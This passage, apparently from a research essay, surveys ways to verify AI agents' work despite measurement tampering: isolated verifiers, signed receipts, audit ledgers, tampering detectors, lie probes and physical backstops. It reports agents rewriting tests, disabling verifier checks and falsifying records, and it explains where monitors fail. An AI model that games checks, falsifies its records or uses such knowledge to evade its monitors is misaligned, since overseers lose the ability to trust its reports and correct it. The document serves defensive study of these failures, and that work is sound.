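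Unlike a random fault, an AI agent can choose its targets, so it is more useful to count the things it would have to take over than to count sensors. If three of the five sensors report through one gateway, a device that passes readings on to the rest of the network, and two report through another, the agent needs only the first gateway to control a majority. If three gateways carry two, two and one of the sensors, an agent that takes over any one gateway still leaves at least three readings untouched.

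Tadj measured the effect of a shared gateway in the simulated food plant, under the conditions where detection had been weakest. Reading a single energy meter four times as often, or making the sensors up to 16 times more precise, left the detection rate for a false energy reading between 10% and 20%. Adding a second energy meter and reading both that often raised it to 86%. An attacker who knew the detector could raise the plant's costs by 93% without detection with one meter, but by only about 15% with a second meter on a separate path. If the attacker could falsify both meters together, they could raise costs by 167%, more than with a single meter, because the software gives more weight to two meters that agree than to one.

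In Fawzi and colleagues' terms, two meters can reveal one false reading but can't correct it, because correction requires fewer than half the meters to be false. The simulation supports this. The defence worked best when it stopped using both meters after they disagreed. Attempts to remove only the false meter sometimes removed the accurate one instead.

Tadj tested only one common cause, a shared network, but there are others. An administrator may be able to change every sensor's settings. A supplier's faulty update can reach all five sensors on the same night, and a technician who calibrates them against one inaccurate instrument will make them agree on the wrong level. The earlier sabotage cases include at least two of these causes, since fast16 could infect the computer on which an engineer repeated a calculation, and Langner infers that one controller could de-calibrate many separate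 sensors at Natanz.

Removing common causes costs money. A plant that buys from several suppliers, for example, needs more spare parts and training. Tadj's rule is that the second meter is worth buying if the probability of an attack, multiplied by the damage avoided, exceeds the cost of the meter and its separate path. The rule is sensible, but nobody has good figures for that probability, least of all when an AI agent might be falsifying the evidence.

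### What a signature adds

Separate wiring is expensive, and authentication can provide some of the same protection. An engineer stores a secret key in the sensor and gives the receiver a key for checking the sensor's codes. For every reading, the sensor uses its key to compute a short code from the value and a counter that never repeats. The receiver checks that the code matches the value and that the counter has advanced. A gateway without the key can delay or drop a reading, but it can't change the value or pass off an old reading as new without failing the check. Tadj therefore treats authentication from the meter to the controller as an alternative to separate gateways. However, if one administrator holds all the keys, the sensors again share a common cause of failure.

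Attestation checks the program that produced a message as well as the message itself. As a device starts, it computes a fingerprint of each program before running it and stores the fingerprints in a protected chip. The verifier sends the device a fresh random number, and the chip signs the number and the fingerprints together, using a key that never leaves the chip. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that the number is the one it sent, and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved programs. If all three checks pass, the verifier knows which device answered and which programs it had loaded.

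Neither technique checks the measurement itself. A thermometer packed in ice will produce a validly signed record of the ice's temperature. If someone has altered a pressure sensor's calibration, the sensor will sign the wrong pressure with a valid key, and attestation will reveal the change only if the fingerprint also covers the calibration data. A verifier who relies on a signed reading also needs some reason to think that nobody interfered with the sensor or its surroundings.

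### A verifier on its own machine

With AI agents, the most obvious common cause is the machine the agent works on, so several 2026 benchmark designs run the verifier elsewhere. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes software that automatically separates the verifier from the agent. The software runs a known correct solution once and builds a list of permitted outputs from the files that change. When an agent later attempts the task, the software copies only the listed files to an isolated environment that contains the tests. The agent can write those files but nothing else the verifier reads. Users must still trust the list and the way the verifier handles the files on it.

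How the verifier handles measurements matters most in coding tasks, where it has to run a program that the agent wrote. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), the verifier rebuilds the program from the agent's source code and ignores any built version left in the workspace. It runs the program under an account that can't write the score or read the expected outputs, and it stops all the agent's processes before computing the score. The score is zero if the build fails, too few tests run or the time limit passes, because otherwise an agent could benefit from breaking the check.

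*sudo L7* (2026) uses a language model as the grader and lets some evidence come from the agent's workspace, but doesn't let that evidence alone decide the grade. The grader receives the test output together with the agent's changes, so it can check whether the agent rewrote the tests. Disabled test checks were the one clear case of measurement tampering in CAISI's figures. The scoring criteria reach the machine only after the agent has finished. The software takes the grade directly from the grader's output, not from a file that the agent could have altered, and compares the grader program's fingerprint with that of the official release. It also records suspicious signs, such as a score file that existed before grading.

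Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, estimated how much such separation achieves. They collected 419 episodes, from 178 benchmark tasks, in which agents exploited or tried to exploit a weakness, and asked whether a single safeguard would have blocked the agent's route. Running the verifier in a separate environment would have blocked the route in 82% to 95% of the affected tasks for each of four weaknesses: the agent could see hidden material, change something the verifier trusted, submit material outside the agreed channel, or influence where the score came from. Running the agent under a restricted account would have blocked about half of the cases involving the first two weaknesses. Blocking network access would have blocked only 2%, because most of these exploits were local.

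These figures suggest that developers should separate the verifier before trying anything more elaborate. But they are estimates made after the event, and an agent facing a separate verifier might have looked for another way to cheat. No form of isolation helped when the verifier passed work even though its own check had broken down, or when the criteria didn't capture the task. Isolation can also fail when the agent submits its work. In one case, the source code the agent was allowed to submit contained a setting that switched off part of the verifier's check, and the isolated verifier gave it full marks.

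Outside benchmarks, an agent's work often produces a changed system rather than a set of files. The verifier then needs its own read access that doesn't pass through the agent's software. If the backup's verifier gets the record count from the agent's server, the agent can falsify the count even when the verifier runs on a separate machine. If the verifier reads a copy taken by a storage system that the agent doesn't administer, the agent can't falsify the count, but the company then relies on the storage system and the people who run it.

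### Who writes the record

Many actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, leave nothing to inspect afterwards, so the verifier depends on a record of the event. *Hearsay* examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the harness wrote the record. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check, and the other three kept an append-only log, also written by the harness.

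A common proposal is to sign each entry. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the agent's runtime, the software that carries out its tool calls, writes a signed receipt for every call. If the language model later reports five search results and the receipt records three, the software detects the mismatch. It also detects calls that the model invented or left out. Receipts are therefore useful against fabrication by the model, provided the model can't change the runtime. They offer no protection if someone has compromised the runtime or if its operator is dishonest, because the runtime can write false receipts.

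*Hearsay* showed that a hash chain can verify even when the records are false. The researchers made a harness omit one of the model's replies from the record in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14, and the hash chain verified in all 28. Records can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. A widely used harness, run unmodified, rejected some of the model's replies for technical reasons and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections. This happened in 19 of 28 runs in one set, and each record looked complete.

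Careful reading didn't reliably detect altered records. One language model flagged 49% of them, along with 5% of the clean ones, and a panel of human readers flagged 37% and 10%. Software did far better by comparing each record with the separate ledger that the researchers kept outside the harness and looking for entries that appeared in only one of the two. In a set of runs for which the researchers had fixed the rules in advance, this found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records. With that many records, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.5%. The method depends on trusting the sandbox that kept the ledger. For the exchanges with the model, the ledger also exactly matched the model provider's own stored copy.

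A company can apply the same idea by taking its second record from a system that the action has to pass through. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent keeps its own log, an authorization server records each approval, and the mail gateway records each delivery. In one scenario, the agent's chat window logs a confirmation for an email, but the authorization server has no matching approval, so the firm's claim is false. In another, the agent's signed log is intact and lists three emails, but the gateway has delivered four.

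Zhao and colleagues prove that no sound rule can confirm such a claim from the agent's log alone, because the log would look the same if the agent had sent another unapproved email and left it out. One well-documented violation can refute the claim, but confirming it requires evidence that nothing is missing. When the evidence is insufficient, the rule returns no verdict and identifies the record that would settle the question. It does this for the fourth email because the gateway shows only which account was used, and a person might also have used that account. The proofs assume that the gateway is accurate and outside the agent's control, and confirmation also requires that no email can bypass it. Zhao and colleagues advise standard setters to ask for a named second writer for every class of important action, and to ask that the two records be compared regularly. The case is a teaching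 example, and nobody has tested how well the method works in practice.

An outside service that an agent calls, such as a bank, can also sign a record of what happened. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service check the agent's authorization, carry out or refuse the request, and write a receipt. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, signs it with its own key, and publishes it in an append-only public log. The owner later searches the log for receipts linked to the agent's authorization, checks the signatures, and decrypts the receipts. The agent and its operator can't forge a receipt because they hold none of the services' keys. In tests on a laptop, creating a receipt took about half a millisecond, not counting the time to send it to the log.

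The owner still has to trust the service, which could collude with the operator or have its key stolen. Receipts can also be missing. An agent that acts without calling any participating service leaves no trace in the log, and a dishonest log operator could return some genuine receipts and withhold others. Figuera suggests that owners search several logs or download a whole log and search it themselves. The larger obstacle is that no services issued such receipts when Figuera wrote, and they had little reason to start.

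Receipts would help much more with a bank transfer than with the backup. The agent administers the database server that receives its commands, so it could falsify a receipt from that server. The company would need a receipt from something else that the restore depends on, such as a storage service run by another firm. Even that receipt would show only that the server had requested last night's data, not that the database now works.

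### When the verifier assumes that the record is genuine

A verifier also has to interpret its evidence correctly. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru et al., 2026) presents Sauron, a verifier that separates proposing claims from checking them. One language model examines the record of the agent's actions and the final state of its environment. It proposes claims, such as "the stored savings goal is $20,000", and cites a source for each. Other software retrieves the source, compares exact values mechanically, and sends less exact claims to a separate model call that sees only the claim and the source. The verdict must rest on claims that passed these checks.

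The researchers tested Sauron on 637 pairs of edited agent records. In most pairs, one record contained a fault and the other was a matching control. The 13 types of fault included a deleted action, a successful result changed to an error, an invented claim of work, and a stored value that no longer matched the agent's report. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the controls. Two other verifiers that received the full record detected 84% and 74%, with false alarms on 13% and 7%. They did especially badly when the agent's report disagreed with the stored data. Sauron handled those cases well by comparing the two.

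On 100 ordinary runs, Sauron disagreed with human judges on only 65 of 2,586 criteria, and all but three of those disagreements were about what the criterion meant. This shows that it reads records accurately. But the test with edited records does not measure whether Sauron can detect tampering, because the benchmark treats the edited record as the truth. When the researchers deleted an action, the correct answer was that the action had not occurred. If a real agent sent a confidential file and then erased the entry, a verifier that answered the same way would conclude that the agent had sent nothing. Sauron can catch an agent that falsifies one source and leaves the other intact, but not one that changes both consistently. Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that Sauron needs reliably recorded evidence and that they have not tested it against agents trained to exploit it.

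Even an accurate record can lead to a meaningless verdict if something goes wrong between the record and the score. Zhu and Chang (2026) describe such a case from their own work in *A Verifier Can Leak the Answer*. They planted faults in a simulated decision program (not a language model) that responds to changing demand and stock levels. Software converted the simulator's records into lists of suspect components, and a solver searched for the smallest set of components that accounted for every list. They wanted to know whether an exact solver would locate the faults better than a quick approximate one. The two made identical choices in all 12 cases and found the planted fault in nine.

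An audit showed why. Each of the most direct tests had interfered with one named component, and the conversion step then produced a list containing only that component. This gave away the planted fault in all nine cases the audit examined. With another shortcut to the answer removed, the software still found the fault in eight of the nine. Both solvers had worked correctly, but the comparison could not show which was better because none of the nine cases had left the solver with a real choice. Zhu and Chang's advice is to "verify the compiler, not only the scorer", where the compiler means the steps that turn raw records into the input for scoring.

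This was a design error rather than tampering, but an agent that could edit a conversion step could cause the same kind of damage deliberately. The protected area therefore has to include every step up to the verdict. In the backup example, protecting the restore log would be pointless if the agent could change the script that turns the log into "restored" or "not restored".

Zhu and Chang replaced their verifier with one that gives a verdict only when it has enough evidence and can match each current record with a comparable reference record. Of 72 units, 55 had enough evidence to be accepted for testing, and 54 of those also had comparable records. Like Sanayei and colleagues, Zhu and Chang assume the records are genuine, so neither verifier could detect a complete and consistent set of false records.

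## Third view: find the tampering in the agent's own knowledge

An agent that has falsified every record may still carry evidence of what it did in its activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. Suppose the agent in the backup example never restored the database and then falsified the listing, the record count and the log. To make all three agree, it probably had to work out what a successful restore would have left behind, and traces of that work may remain in its activations. A verifier that can read the activations has a larger observation *O*, so *O*(good) and *O*(bad) may differ even when every outside reading is the same.

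Looking for tampering in the agent's own knowledge is the only kind of check that could still work after the agent had falsified every outside measurement consistently. But it requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents its agent from a developer would depend on the developer to run the check.

### The vault with the deceived camera

The idea took shape at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond by controlling a building full of sensors and actuators. Its core is a predictor, which uses a camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out a sequence whose predicted footage they would rate highly.

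Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predicted footage would still show a diamond on its pedestal, so people would rate it as highly as footage of a real one.

Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense "know" about the tampering, because once the camera no longer shows the room, the predictor can only forecast the footage correctly by taking the tampering into account. This is latent knowledge, meaning information that a model uses but does not output. The tampering is also a simple fact about the world. People understand what it means for a camera to show something false, and they can ask about it without judging the AI's intentions.

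More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues recommend independent sensors, but they don't want to rely on them because a sufficiently capable system might falsify the readings from all of them. They also think it is unnecessarily dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from the system guarding it.

The approach starts by training a second output, called a reporter, that shares the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply correct answers in simple cases, and the hope is that the reporter will also answer honestly in complicated ones.

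Two different kinds of reporter would fit those simple answers perfectly. A direct translator converts the predictor's own model of the situation into an answer, while a human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage. They agree whenever people can tell what happened, but after undetectable tampering the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe. The training data can't show which one training has produced, just as a verifier can't distinguish two states that give identical readings. If people's answers contain mistakes, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces them.

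It may also be hard to translate the predictor's knowledge into human terms. The predictor might record what is at every point in space, while a person thinks in terms such as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that would work in the worst case, so they rejected a proposal if they found a single plausible counterexample. They therefore did not show that simple training usually produces a human simulator, which is a question for experiments.

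### Four datasets with known answers

Roger and colleagues, at Redwood Research, ran the first experiments on the version of this problem with several measurements. Each example in their four datasets has a text, several yes-or-no measurements of an outcome, and a true label, which they withheld from the detection techniques.

| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
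| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is still in a simulated vault after a short program has run | The vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness, and its printed description | Programs built only from 29 simple kinds of action |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story really reaches its profit target | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phoning the bank, and in the transactions | Stories in very simple English |
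| Text properties | A passage meets the last condition on a list, which triggers three edits | Whether the edited passage has positive emotions, predictions and a reference to a film | Passages with a separate set of conditions and no misleading edits |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description asks | Whether it passes each of 5 to 10 tests | Programs of at most four lines |

In the trusted examples, the measurements always match the outcome. In the untrusted ones, all the measurements may be positive even though the outcome never happened, which Roger and colleagues call a fake positive. In a real positive, all the measurements are positive and the outcome did happen. The task is to tell the two apart without any labeled fakes. The vault training data contain 5,000 trusted examples and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 40% are real positives and 10% are fake.

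In one fake positive from the vault data, a "robber" takes the diamond but leaves a rock of the same hardness, while a "protector" has changed how the vault reports shine and contents. The stories are closer to the work of an AI agent. In some, the AI plans to set up a false bank website instead of earning the money. To make the task harder, the researchers also included plans in which the AI earns the money and the auditor gets an honest report, but the methods sound like tampering, such as hacking and forgery. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the stories and supplied both the auditor's findings and the true outcome, so what counts as true in this data is GPT-4's opinion.

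The other two datasets are less like falsified evidence. In the text data, an unrelated condition triggers edits that happen to resemble the expected ones. In the function data, a fake positive is a wrong program that passes every test. For example, a program that should add two numbers might double the first one instead, and pass because every test uses a pair of equal numbers. The test results are accurate, so the problem is weak tests rather than measurement tampering.

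### Training a detector without labeled fakes

Roger and colleagues first trained small language models, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, to predict the measurements from the text. These models read about the actions of other programs and characters and had not tampered with anything themselves, so the experiments test what an informed observer represents rather than what an agent that has tampered represents. To apply the techniques to an agent, Roger and colleagues suggest training it further until it can predict the measurements its own actions will produce.

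The researchers used two simple baselines. One trains a model only on the trusted examples to predict whether all the measurements are positive, in the hope that it learns to recognise the outcome. The other trains a model to predict the measurements in every example and treats an unconfident prediction as a warning. As an upper reference, they trained a probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's activations) on the true labels, which nobody would have in practice. They also trained a whole model on these labels as a looser upper limit.

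The simplest of the new techniques keeps the measurement predictor fixed and trains a probe on its activations, using only the trusted examples. The probe can easily learn to predict whether the measurements will look positive instead of the actual outcome, because the activations encode both and the two always match in trusted examples.

Probing for evidence of tampering uses the cases in which measurements disagree. If the vault still appears to be shiny but its description no longer mentions a diamond, something has probably interfered with one of them. The researchers collect these inconsistent untrusted examples, add the trusted ones, and discard the rest. They set *z* = 1 for an example with consistent measurements and *z* = 0 for an inconsistent one, and choose the probe that minimises the average of

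−*z* log *p* − (1 − *z*) log(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the probe's estimate that the example is consistent. They then apply the probe to untrusted examples in which every measurement is positive. A low score means that the activations resemble those for botched tampering, even though all the measurements agree.

Dirtiness probing trains a probe to separate trusted positive examples from untrusted ones. The untrusted group contains both real and fake positives, but the fakes may differ more from the trusted examples, in which case the probe will give them a higher probability of being in the untrusted group.

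Probing after concept erasure, or PACE, removes the misleading information before training the probe. The researchers average the activations of untrusted examples whose measurements are all positive, average those of the other untrusted examples, and subtract one average from the other. If *n* is this difference scaled to length 1, they replace each set of activations *a* with

*a*′ = *a* − (*a* · *n*)*n*.

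A linear probe can then no longer detect whether all the measurements are positive. The researchers train a new probe on the trusted examples, and anything it still detects may be the outcome itself.

Exclusion fine-tuning changes the whole model. It keeps training the model to predict each measurement, but when it trains the model to predict whether all the measurements are positive, it leaves out the untrusted examples in which they all are. This is meant to stop the model from learning that signs of tampering also lead to a positive result. Roger and colleagues doubt that this explains the method's success on the vault data, because it scored 0.89 there and 0.90 without the separate predictions of each measurement.

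These scores are AUROCs. An AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen real positive higher than a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### What the detectors achieved

Probing for evidence of tampering did best overall. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) cites the technique's original scores as 0.95 on the vault data and 0.86 on the stories. In Roger and colleagues' illustration with one model on the vault data, the technique scored 0.93 and dirtiness probing scored 0.91.

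A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 can still raise many false alarms. If the scores for real and fake positives follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 95% of the fakes will also flag about a quarter of the real positives. With an AUROC of 0.86, it would flag more than half of them to catch the same share of fakes. Roger and colleagues were able to choose a threshold without labels by fitting two bell curves to the scores. They aimed to miss 5% of the fakes in the vault data and missed 3.8% with one probe and 3.5% with the other.

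Four techniques beat the baselines on the vault data. The paper is inconsistent about how close they came to the probe trained on true labels. One passage puts all of them well short of it, but the summary table describes four as close. On the stories, the probe trained on true labels was almost perfect. The three main probing techniques beat the baselines but fell far short of it, and exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. The probe trained only on trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so it tended to rank fakes above real successes.

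On the text data, probing for evidence of tampering clearly beat the baselines but not the upper reference. On the function data, no technique beat the simplest baselines. The model there was also bad at predicting individual test results, with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.97 for the vault's measurements. If a model can't predict whether a program will pass a test, there may be no useful knowledge for a probe to find.

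Some of the vault results barely changed when the programming language's keywords were replaced with random letters, and the detectors worked about as well on kinds of tampering they had not been trained on. But the best technique failed on a variation that added a note to each story about whether the auditor would find conflicting or suspicious evidence. The probe then seems to have learned to detect whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering, and there is no such evidence when tampering succeeds completely. This is close to ARC's human simulator, since the probe tracked what an overseer would see instead of what was true. Training a whole new model on the same distinction worked much better, with some versions scoring between 0.90 and 0.95.

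### Why tampering might be easier to find than other hidden knowledge

Roger and colleagues think detecting measurement tampering may be much easier than extracting knowledge in general, because tampering has a structure that a detector can use. If an agent tries to falsify two cameras and succeeds with only one, their footage conflicts, whereas if it honestly tries to protect the diamond and fails, both cameras show that the diamond is gone. Failed tampering can therefore provide examples for a detector, as long as the model represents failed and successful tampering similarly.

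In a real positive, every measurement is positive for a single reason, that the diamond is there, whereas in a fake one someone has had to make each measurement look right. An accurate predictor might therefore reach the same prediction through different internal steps in the two cases, and a detector could look for steps that never occur in trusted examples.

This argument needs several measurements, or one as detailed as a video, because a single yes-or-no answer can't conflict with itself. The measurements must also fail separately. If an agent tries to falsify three measurements, with an independent 90% chance of success on each, they conflict in 27% of its attempts. If one change falsifies all three together, they never conflict, and the best technique has no examples to train on. In the backup example, a common-mode failure could therefore remove the training examples as well as make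 the readings dependent on each other.

Measurements can also conflict without tampering. A restore that crashes halfway may leave the right file name but too few records, and a probe trained on such cases would learn to detect crashes. Roger and colleagues accept that in their text and function datasets, where the technique did less well, conflicting measurements are not strong evidence of tampering.

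The detector also needs examples that are free of tampering. A developer might collect them early, while the agent still imitates people and its actions are easy to understand. A company could have engineers check some restores by hand. If an agent has tampered with some of these cases, the detector will learn to treat that tampering as normal, just as a process model fitted to falsified readings would. Trusted cases also tend to be simple, so even clean ones may not prepare the detector for complicated work.

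The hardest condition to establish is that the model represents real and fake success differently. ARC's argument for this is fairly strong for a model that predicts the results of novel and complicated tampering, but weaker for an agent that tampers out of habit. Reinforcement learning might teach an agent that editing a certain log leads to a pass, and the agent could repeat the edit without working out whether the database is back. A measurement predictor can also take shortcuts. Roger and colleagues note that it could predict the result of each test of a program by examining only the lines that the test runs, without representing whether the whole program is correct. In these cases the activations may look the same in the good and bad states, and reading them would add nothing.

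Roger and colleagues call their optimism about this approach "quite speculative". They add that it may fail when someone other than the agent attacks the measurements. If an honest agent protects a camera from hackers, its activations may contain signs of attempted tampering, and a detector might flag the protection as tampering.

If the conditions do hold, these detectors, unlike outside measurements, need only the model's prediction of what an action will do, so a company could check the action before allowing it. But the company would have to trust the prediction and the detector in the rare cases where a mistake could be disastrous, and Roger and colleagues are unsure how reliable either can become.

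### Reception of the benchmark

On the forum where the team announced the work, a reader asked about an AI that runs a power plant and interferes with things nobody measures. A member of the team replied that the method is meant for failures that build up over many actions and whose effects someone could measure in the part of the world the AI can reach, and that an AI escaping in a few actions would be a different, high-stakes problem. That limit seems reasonable, but it makes the method depend heavily on whoever chooses the measurements.

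A later reviewer on the forum praised the idea of a common test for techniques from different fields, but found some of the tasks convoluted and doubted that most important tasks allow robust, redundant measurements. The reviewer was also disappointed that the paper had only two citations at the time, and had seen nobody on the forum use the benchmark. The reviewer thought that submitting the paper to a machine-learning conference and using simpler datasets might have helped.

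Daniels and colleagues did use two of the datasets in 2025. Probing for evidence of tampering again scored best, with 0.985 on the vault data and 0.961 on the stories. They warn against comparing these scores directly with those from 2023, and suspect that the two sets differ because of the random starting values and the order of the training data. If so, scores from any single set of runs deserve caution, because those factors changed the score on the stories by 0.10.

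The ACE method addresses ARC's problem that two different reporters can fit the same answers. It trains two classifiers on the trusted examples, where appearance and outcome always match. It then gives them untrusted examples without the measurements and trains them to disagree confidently on those where they already disagree most. Ideally, one classifier learns to track the outcome and the other the appearance. Tampering in these datasets only makes failures look like successes, so the classifier that rejects the disputed examples should be the one tracking the outcome.

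ACE came within 0.01 of the best technique on the vault data. It did less well on the stories but still clearly beat the baselines. Because it doesn't need conflicting measurements, it might work against an agent whose tampering never visibly fails. But it needs a minimum estimate of how often appearance and outcome differ. Daniels and colleagues set this at 10%, about the actual share of fakes in their data, but a company would not know the share for its own agent. The classifiers can also disagree about something irrelevant.

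### Looking for unusual reasoning

The next idea from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), mechanistic anomaly detection, looks for outputs that a model reached in an unusual way, even if the outputs themselves look normal. It doesn't involve training a model to answer questions. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the vault example to distinguish predicting that the diamond will stay from predicting that someone will tamper with the cameras. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* argues that if corrupting sensors is easier than achieving a goal, searching for results that look good may produce powerful systems that find creative ways to corrupt the sensors.

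An early experiment used "quirky" language models, which researchers had trained to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), the detector learns only from Alice's easy questions. Probes at every layer of the model produce a list of numbers *x* for each question. The researchers calculate the average *μ* of these lists and a matrix *Σ* that describes how the numbers vary together. For a new question, the detector computes

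√((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)),

a distance that allows for the normal spread of the numbers. A large distance is a warning. The researchers tested whether it separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. Had they used Alice's easy questions for the comparison, a detector that merely noticed difficulty could have scored well.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested detectors using many kinds of internal features and scoring methods. Some detectors separated the cases well on some tasks, but none was effective across all the models and tasks. They conclude that the technique may suit low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and tests.

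*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) replaces distances between activations with influence functions, which estimate how strongly a model's behaviour on two examples depends on the same parameters. A checker who receives a finished model and examples of its normal behaviour can then test whether a new output depends on the same mechanisms as those examples. This is closer to what ARC wanted, since two calculations may produce similar activations for different reasons. The method still requires trusted examples that cover the legitimate ways of doing a task. Otherwise, an honest agent that finds a new way will look anomalous.

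### Detectors for lies

Most recent work on models' hidden knowledge concerns lies. This work is relevant because an agent that has falsified a record may also have to make a false statement about it. But *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) points out that a lie detector scores only statements, and a model can conceal a lot without stating anything false.

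Researchers usually train a deception probe on pairs of honest and deceptive responses. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduces a standard probe of this kind, tests it on role-playing scenarios, and then builds similar probes for Chinese models. The standard probe uses logistic regression to separate the two groups based on the activations after layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model from Meta.

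The best evidence that such probes detect something general comes from *Rift* (2026). Different models have different numbers of activations, so *Rift* described each response by how closely its activations resembled those for the same 48 reference texts in every model. A probe trained on Qwen models could detect deception in two other families of small models, Phi-3 and SmolLM2. It also transferred, at least partly, between languages and between ways of prompting a lie.

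*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested probes trained to detect particular types of deception. In only 8 of 16 cases was the matching probe among the three best for its type. Probes for other types often detected evasion and forgery well, which suggests that the probes share a general signal of deceptive intent. The researchers consider it unclear whether any of this carries over to agents that plan and use tools, where measurement tampering would occur.

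Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families. They asked a model a neutral question to establish what it believed, then pressured it and looked for contradictions. After they trained Google's Gemma 3 models to recognise lies in transcripts, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new types. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 that caught 95% of lies would also flag about three quarters of truthful statements. The experiment trained models to give written verdicts and did not probe activations, so the result is only indirect evidence against probes.

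Larger models did better without special training. Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 when Hopkins and colleagues asked it about lies. Models of all sizes did better when asked whether *another* AI had lied, which they could answer from the transcript alone. High scores like these therefore don't prove that a model can report its own hidden knowledge, and they would not help if the transcript were false.

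Hopkins and colleagues also suggest that a model may have no access to the cause of its answer. In one of their settings, a model chose a wrong option because it was marked with a star, then gave a plausible reason that didn't mention the star. If the part of the model that wrote the explanation had no information about the star's effect, the model was not concealing anything. The same could be true of an agent that tampers out of habit and then sincerely reports success.

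It is also hard to tell which test cases are real lies. When Hopkins and colleagues had a stronger model review the labels, about 25% changed. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, found that many models trained as test cases did not verifiably believe the opposite of what they said, so earlier results, good and bad, are hard to interpret. They built 13 reasoning models whose written reasoning confirmed the hidden belief. Detectors worked better on more capable models when the models were prompted to lie, but every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse when the models had been trained to lie.

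The problem was still open in July 2026, when 19 teams spent a month competing to build a better lie detector, according to EleutherAI, a research group that took part. Such work needs models that outsiders can open and run, which excludes the strongest commercial agents. The drop that Cooney and colleagues found for trained-in lies is the most worrying result for a verifier, because the agents that have altered their own tests so far seem mostly to have learned to do so in training, without being prompted to deceive anyone.

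## Fourth view: make safety not depend on the readings

A spring holds a pressure relief valve shut until the pressure in the vessel is high enough to push it open. The valve responds to the state of the vessel, not to the display or the log, so it can act differently in a good and a bad state even when *O*(good) = *O*(bad). It works the same way whether an agent is lying, mistaken or repeating a habit from training.

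The other three approaches try to catch a deceiver, and a single miss could allow a disaster. If the agent has no way to cause the disaster, a miss does much less harm, and nobody has to estimate how clever the agent is or what it knows about the checks. The case for this approach is strongest when only a few outcomes are intolerable and a simple device can prevent each of them.

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, came to this view after years of finding and fixing flaws in energy systems. *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025) reports that they came to see patching every flaw as impossible and wanted a "physical backstop" instead. They assume that a skilled and determined attacker will get in. That seems reasonable now that AI agents in a consultancy's isolated laboratory have reached an industrial control network in just over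 16 minutes (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*).

### Consequence-driven engineering

The laboratory's method, consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering, has four phases. *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) describes the first, in which a team of engineers and security staff lists events that would stop the organisation from doing its essential work. It drops those that nobody could cause through computers and ranks the rest by how bad they would be. The team assumes that the adversary already has every password, can physically reach the equipment, understands the process and has the necessary tools. An AI agent that runs a plant would satisfy several of these assumptions from the start, though they may sound extreme for an outside attacker.

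In the second phase, the team maps the systems, people and suppliers involved in the worst events. It looks for "unverified trust", which includes anything the organisation relies on without checking. In the third phase, the team works out what an adversary would need to know and access to cause each event.

In the fourth phase, the team tries to make the event impossible. *CCE Phase 4* (Miller and Freeman, 2020) distinguishes protections, which rule out the outcome, from mitigations, which only help people detect an attack, contain it or recover. In one example, a controller switches a storage tank's pump on and off. As a protection, engineers add a separate float switch that physically disconnects the pump from its power supply when the liquid gets too high. Someone who has taken over the controller and the display still can't overfill the tank by cyber means alone.

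Idaho National Laboratory's *CCE Case Study* (2020) works through all four phases for a fictional dairy that supplies cheese and milk products to hundreds of school districts and hospitals. The dairy heats its milk to kill bacteria, and the team considers four ways an attacker could interfere with the heating. The team scores each one from 0 to 5 on four criteria, multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results.

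| Event | Public safety (weight 3) | Financial loss (weight 3) | Lost production (weight 2) | Reputation (weight 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk stays hot too long | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Milk gets too hot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
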